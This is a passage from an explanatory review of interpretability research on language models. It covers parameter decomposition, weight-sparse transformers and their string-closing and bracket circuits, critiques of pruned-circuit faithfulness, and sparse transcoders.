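The difficulty is mostly in the MLPs. Splitting a matrix doesn't change the neurons, and each neuron still applies its nonlinear function to the combined input from all the subcomponents. If two subcomponents drive the same neuron, the effect of one can depend on the other, as with the surname and the bracket in the citation example.

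Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to expect each subcomponent to interact with only some of the others. A network that looks up the city of the Eiffel Tower and does arithmetic with months in the same MLP would make mistakes if the two computations disturbed each other, so training should keep them from interfering. To test this, they measured how much pairs of subcomponents connect to the same neurons and how often both are important at once. Most pairs scored low. The high scores came mainly from subcomponents that belong to the same group, and from a few that are almost always active and interact with nearly all the others.

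The measure is crude, as they acknowledge, and doesn't include effects on the output. The second layer also had unusually many strong interactions, which they take as a possible sign that the decomposition went wrong there.

### When the parts do not add up

All these methods assume that the weights for different functions add together. Olah and colleagues made the same assumption when they first described weight superposition, but later doubted it in their note on interference weights.

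Olah and colleagues give the example of a network that has to double two features. Suppose the features are rarely present together and share one number h, equal to the first minus the second. Multiplying h by 2 doubles whichever feature is present. A larger network, with a separate number for each feature, would need two weights of 2. The small network's single weight is also 2, rather than their sum, 4. Olah and colleagues think shared weights may sometimes behave more like a maximum than a sum.

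The weight could also be treated as a single part, "double this number", which both features use. Olah and colleagues find this tempting here, but less natural when features share weights only partly. The three features at 120 degrees in a plane show why. If each feature gets a rank-one part that doubles it, the parts add up to a matrix that triples everything. Shrinking each part by a third makes the total double its input, as it should, but the part for feature 1 then multiplies that feature by only 4/3. The parts for features 2 and 3 supply the remaining 2/3, so all three parts are needed even when only feature 1 is present.

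Braun and colleagues would probably not regard this as a failure. They argue that a layer that applies the same linear map to everything should count as one part with several dimensions, because parts are steps in the network's algorithm rather than representations of properties. On that view, "double everything" correctly describes the plane. This describes what the matrix does well, but it doesn't explain what any weight does for one feature and not for another.

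Bushnaq and colleagues may have run into a version of this problem. In some of their decompositions, a subcomponent seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when its input was positive and the other when it was negative. Their penalty on frequently used subcomponents encourages subcomponents like this to split. The penalty can't help when two features share a single number, because every part of the weight receives that same number as input.

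Interference also limits how cleanly the parts can separate. If the two A neurons also represented a third concept, no part could respond to cats while ignoring both cars and the third concept. In larger layers the overlaps can be small, and the methods rely on the network working well despite them.

The same overlaps affect the connections between subcomponents. Subcomponents in different layers have virtual weights between them, just as transcoder features do, and Turner and colleagues expect these weights to show the same kinds of interference, according to their Transformer Circuits Thread note on the one-layer transformer. In the 67-million-parameter model, thousands of subcomponents share a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so many of them must respond slightly to each other's output. Causal importance filters out most of these responses, since a subcomponent can be active without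 being needed. Each subcomponent's contribution to the weights is fixed, but its importance varies with the text, so filtering by importance describes a connection only for a particular text.

Making that choice also takes a lot of compute. In VPD, a separate transformer predicts the importances from the model's activations. Judging by its listed dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study. It also uses the words that come after the current one, which the model under study does not. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need larger predictors and more careful searches for harmful removals. Decomposing a model only for a chosen kind of text would take less effort, but it would miss whatever the same weights do on other text.

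## Training models to have few connections

Researchers who rewrite or split a finished network's weights have to start from whatever mixture training produced. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero.

A matrix can have few weights and still have weights with more than one meaning. The matrix in the cats and cars example had only two nonzero weights, and cats and cars shared both. But limiting connections during training changes what the neurons come to represent. Suppose a network recognizes cats from three inputs and cars from three others. With one neuron for each concept, it needs six weights. If both neurons respond to both concepts, each needs a weight from all six inputs, for a total of 12. Limiting the network to six weights therefore favors keeping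 the concepts apart, as long as there are enough neurons to do so.

### Forcing weights to zero

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. Weights at zero still received updates, so a connection could return if an update made its weight large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

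They also kept only the largest quarter of activations at most points in the network and set the rest to zero. One part that stayed dense was a table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens, and the table's numbers are easy to interpret.

To test whether these models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They gave every neuron, attention channel and connection point to the residual stream an on/off switch, and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few parts on as possible. They held every part that was off at its average activation. They usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability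 of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

Circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuits were sufficient for the task, because they still did it when the rest of the model was held at its average values, and necessary, because holding only the circuit's parts at their averages badly hurt the model's performance.

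### Nine weights that close a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quote that opened it, single or double. The circuit that chooses the closing quote has nine weights. It uses two neurons in the first layer, one attention head much later, and five channels of the residual stream (each channel is one number in the shared vector).

| From | To | What the weight does |
|---|---|---|
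| Channel 207 | Neuron 863 | Signals an opening double quote |
| Channel 205 | Neuron 2790 | Signals an opening single quote |
| Neuron 863 | Channel 985 | Counts the double quote as a quote |
| Neuron 2790 | Channel 985 | Counts the single quote as a quote |
| Neuron 863 | Channel 460 | Marks the quote as double |
| Neuron 2790 | Channel 460 | Marks the quote as single |
| Channel 985 | Attention key | Lets later positions find the quote |
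| Channel 460 | Attention value | Supplies the type of quote to copy |
| Attention value | Channel 83 | Writes the copied type where the string must close |

In a simplified version, the first neuron outputs 1 for a double quote, the second outputs 1 for a single quote, and both output 0 otherwise. Channel 985 adds the two outputs, so it is 1 for either quote. Channel 460 subtracts the second from the first, so it is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote. The attention head attends to the position where channel 985 is high and copies the value of channel 460 from there. A positive value makes a closing double quote more likely, and a negative value makes a closing single quote more likely.

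A reader can predict the effect of editing this version. Deleting the weight from neuron 2790 to channel 460 would leave single quotes without a type, but double quotes would still work. In the cats and cars matrix, by contrast, deleting one weight changed every connection.

The description holds for this task, and parts of it hold more widely. On ordinary code, channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, although Gao and colleagues chose it as an especially clean example. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network. Nine of these are in the circuit, and the other 32 may matter for other code.

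### Predicting a mistake

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and writes the result to channel 1249. A later head makes the model output two closing brackets if that value is above a threshold.

Averaging is a poor way to count open brackets, because two among ten tokens and one among five both give 0.2. A nested list with two open brackets among 40 tokens would give only 0.05, so if the threshold were 0.15, the model would treat the list as flat. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as flat, and it did, even with the whole model intact. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake, making the model close a flat list twice.

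These errors are better evidence for the explanation than a low task loss, because the researchers predicted them from the circuit and then found them outside the original task. But this circuit was much harder to trace. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out parts with 1,217 more connections. Gao and colleagues also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They think it would be hard to make progress on such a circuit without already knowing the task. More complex circuits often still spread concepts over several parts that also do other things.

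### Circuits the model may not use

In February 2026 Drori, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, as expected. On the third, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked readable, but four tests gave reason to doubt that they described the original model.

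The first was a nonsense task. Drori pruned a model to predict "is" after a sentence opening with a male name and "when" after one with a female name, instead of "he" and "she". A circuit of about 30 nodes (neurons or channels) did this with a loss below 0.05, while the real pronoun task needed about ten. The larger circuit for the nonsense task is reassuring, but pruning had still built a small circuit for something the model had no reason to have learned.

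The original model attends strongly to the name when it chooses a pronoun. In one pruned circuit, the same attention head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining value channels responded to names and hardly to anything else. It moved the information differently from the original model, so it doesn't show how that model locates the name.

Individual nodes also changed meaning. One that responded positively to male names in the full model responded negatively to female names in the pruned circuit. A node that detected questions in another circuit did not distinguish them from statements in the full model. Someone who labelled a weight from the pruned circuit alone would have attached the wrong concept to it.

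The last test was whether circuits generalize like the model they came from. After "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should predict "him", to match Leo. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Only a prompt with two names of the same gender separates these rules. The larger of the two models Drori tested this way got 89 per cent of opposite-gender prompts right and 81 per cent of same-gender ones, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Drori pruned it 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts.

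Part of the trouble may come from normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the output. Removing most of the network makes the stream smaller, so normalization enlarges what is left and a weak signal can produce a confident answer. Fixing the normalization scales at their original values made the circuits much larger. It improved generalization in the larger model but worsened it in the smaller one.

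Drori's criticism is about the pruning method and does not show that sparse training fails. It also applies less directly to the original circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues held them at their average values. When Drori used averages for the pronoun task, the circuits had about 100 nodes, which may make them more faithful but much harder to read. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits do not pass a stricter test, in which supposedly irrelevant nodes take values from other texts.

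A researcher in parameter decomposition replied to Drori that the same problem occurs in that field. In a large network, one can choose which nodes to remove so that their side effects cancel, and so get nearly any result from the few that remain. The researcher suggested removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of nodes, as Bushnaq and colleagues did when their six-part circuit for "her" failed. The researcher also suspected, but had not checked, that recent circuits made of ordinary neurons have the same problem. Arora and colleagues also held everything outside their neuron circuits at its average value.

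### Testing one weight in the whole model

Researchers can study a single weight without pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time from the MLPs of otherwise complete models and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when a weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

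They tested a rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.0001, that recovers 90 per cent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.0009, that recovers 10 per cent. The score is the smaller of the first fraction and one minus the second, which here are both 0.9. A rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all positions.

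The strictest version of the test used ten new samples of text for each weight:

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture, so the difference between them is good evidence that sparse training makes single weights easier to describe. Still, most nonzero weights in the sparse models failed. Some may do something the rules cannot express, because the rules could use only nearby tokens. One weight in a string-closing circuit scored −0.98 with rules limited to the current token and 0.83 with rules that could use tokens up to eight positions back.

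A neuron with a simple label can also have inputs with narrower roles. One neuron in the Gao model responds to numbers, and some of its nine input weights matter for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit ones. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron for verbs of speech gets positive input on words like "said" and "whispered" and negative input on "thought" and "believed". We can see from these weights how the network separates similar verbs, which we can't see from the neuron's activation.

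Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a rule describes when a weight matters but not what the weight computes. For example, a weight that matters at quotation marks might detect a quote, identify its type or suppress a wrong ending.

### The price of sparsity

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better. A wider model has more neurons to keep concepts apart, and each neuron has fewer connections on average.

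Gao and colleagues plotted this trade-off for models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights. They found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Better software could reduce this, but modern chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the hardware that does this performs about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to reach the abilities of the best models.

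OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two ways to reduce the compute needed: training for interpretability more efficiently, and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Later work has applied versions of both to larger models, but none of it includes a large weight-sparse model trained from scratch.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models with a penalty on attention between tokens. OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44 per cent of its attention links, while its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks then needed up to 100 times fewer connections between attention heads and MLPs. But the training removed links between positions in a text and left the weights inside each head and MLP dense, so each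 weight can still serve many concepts.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix W of an already trained model as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each unit between A and B connects to only a few inputs and a few outputs. Yan, Huang and colleagues applied this to single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, where they had to retrain the nonzero values to stop errors from building up. At the same accuracy, their circuits needed fewer connections than those from transcoders or VPD, the parameter decomposition method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

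This takes much less compute than sparse training, but it cannot change what the original neurons represent. For the cats and cars matrix, it could return the two nonzero weights as separate units, and each would still mix cats with cars.

### Bridges to a dense model

The readable weights in a sparse model show how that model works but, as with a transcoder, they explain a dense model only if both models compute their answers in the same way.

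Some indirect evidence suggests that sparse and dense models work similarly. The tokens that sparse models predict poorly are largely the same ones that dense models predict poorly, and dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists that the bracket circuit got wrong. Both results could occur even if the models used different circuits, since several ways of counting brackets could fail on long lists.

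Gao and colleagues therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with "bridges" between them. Before each attention layer and each MLP, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also runs hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and pushes their output towards the dense model's. Each hybrid crosses only once because, with a total of eight attention and MLP layers, there would otherwise be 2⁸ = 256 ways to mix the two models, too many to run at every training step.

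Researchers tested the bridges by changing one channel in a four-layer sparse model and translating the change into its four-layer dense partner. The channel recorded the type of quote that opened a string. When they moved it from "double" to "single", the dense model became far more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a channel that recorded whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

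These experiments show that the dense model has directions with roughly the same roles as the two sparse channels. They do not test whether the dense model's weights connect those directions the way the sparse model's weights connect the channels. Gao and colleagues present the results as preliminary, and suggest bridging only a narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, to reduce the computation needed for a large model.

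The relation between sparse and dense models is clearer when the sparse model is trained first. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP but only eight active at a time. Its weights are dense, but its neurons are much easier to label than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. They then trained a smaller, ordinary MLP to imitate a sparse one. Each neuron in the smaller MLP mixed about 150 of the original neurons, and its weights reflected the mixture. We can tell what these dense neurons combine because they learned from a sparse layer with known parts, but nobody has such an original for an ordinary dense model.

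The same model allows a rare test of transcoders against a known answer. Korznikov and colleagues gave a transcoder the right number of features and let the right number be active at once. Even so, its features' output directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.71 with those of the true neurons. For a sparse autoencoder, the figure was 0.47.

### Transcoders with few connections

Drori has also tried making the substitute sparse instead of the model itself. In an ordinary cross-layer transcoder, a feature usually receives many small contributions as well as a few large ones. If 400 active features each add 0.01, their total of 4 exceeds a single contribution of 2. Leaving out the small connections after training can therefore change what the feature does.

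Drori's method learns which connections to keep while it trains the features. It gives each virtual weight V a switch M, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. The input to a later feature is then

the sum, over earlier features, of M × V × the earlier feature's activation

A penalty on the switches turns off connections that contribute little. Each switch is set the same way for every text, so the result is a global list of connections. The penalty should also remove many interference weights, such as those between features that are never active together. A second set of dictionaries covers the output of attention layers, which ordinary virtual weights leave out. However, the attention patterns still come from the original model.

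Sparse connections could cause the transcoder to compute its answers differently from the model. To discourage this, training also computes the features in the usual way, directly from the original model's activations, and penalizes differences between the two sets of results.

Drori tested the method on Pythia-70M, which has six layers. The error fell as the number of connections per feature rose, but it stayed high even with many connections because mistakes in early layers carried over into later ones. Many features never became active, but this also happened with ordinary training in this set-up, so sparse connections were probably not the main cause.

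In a version with a median of about 100 connections per feature, many features and their strongest connections made sense, but some features had no visible pattern. One feature, for capitalized words after "of", had 169 incoming connections. Drori doubted that these features were more informative than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries, and expected a clear improvement only with fewer than 20 connections per feature.

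Feature splitting makes it hard to keep the number of connections small, because a later feature that responds to animals may need separate connections from features for elephants, lizards, cats and many others.
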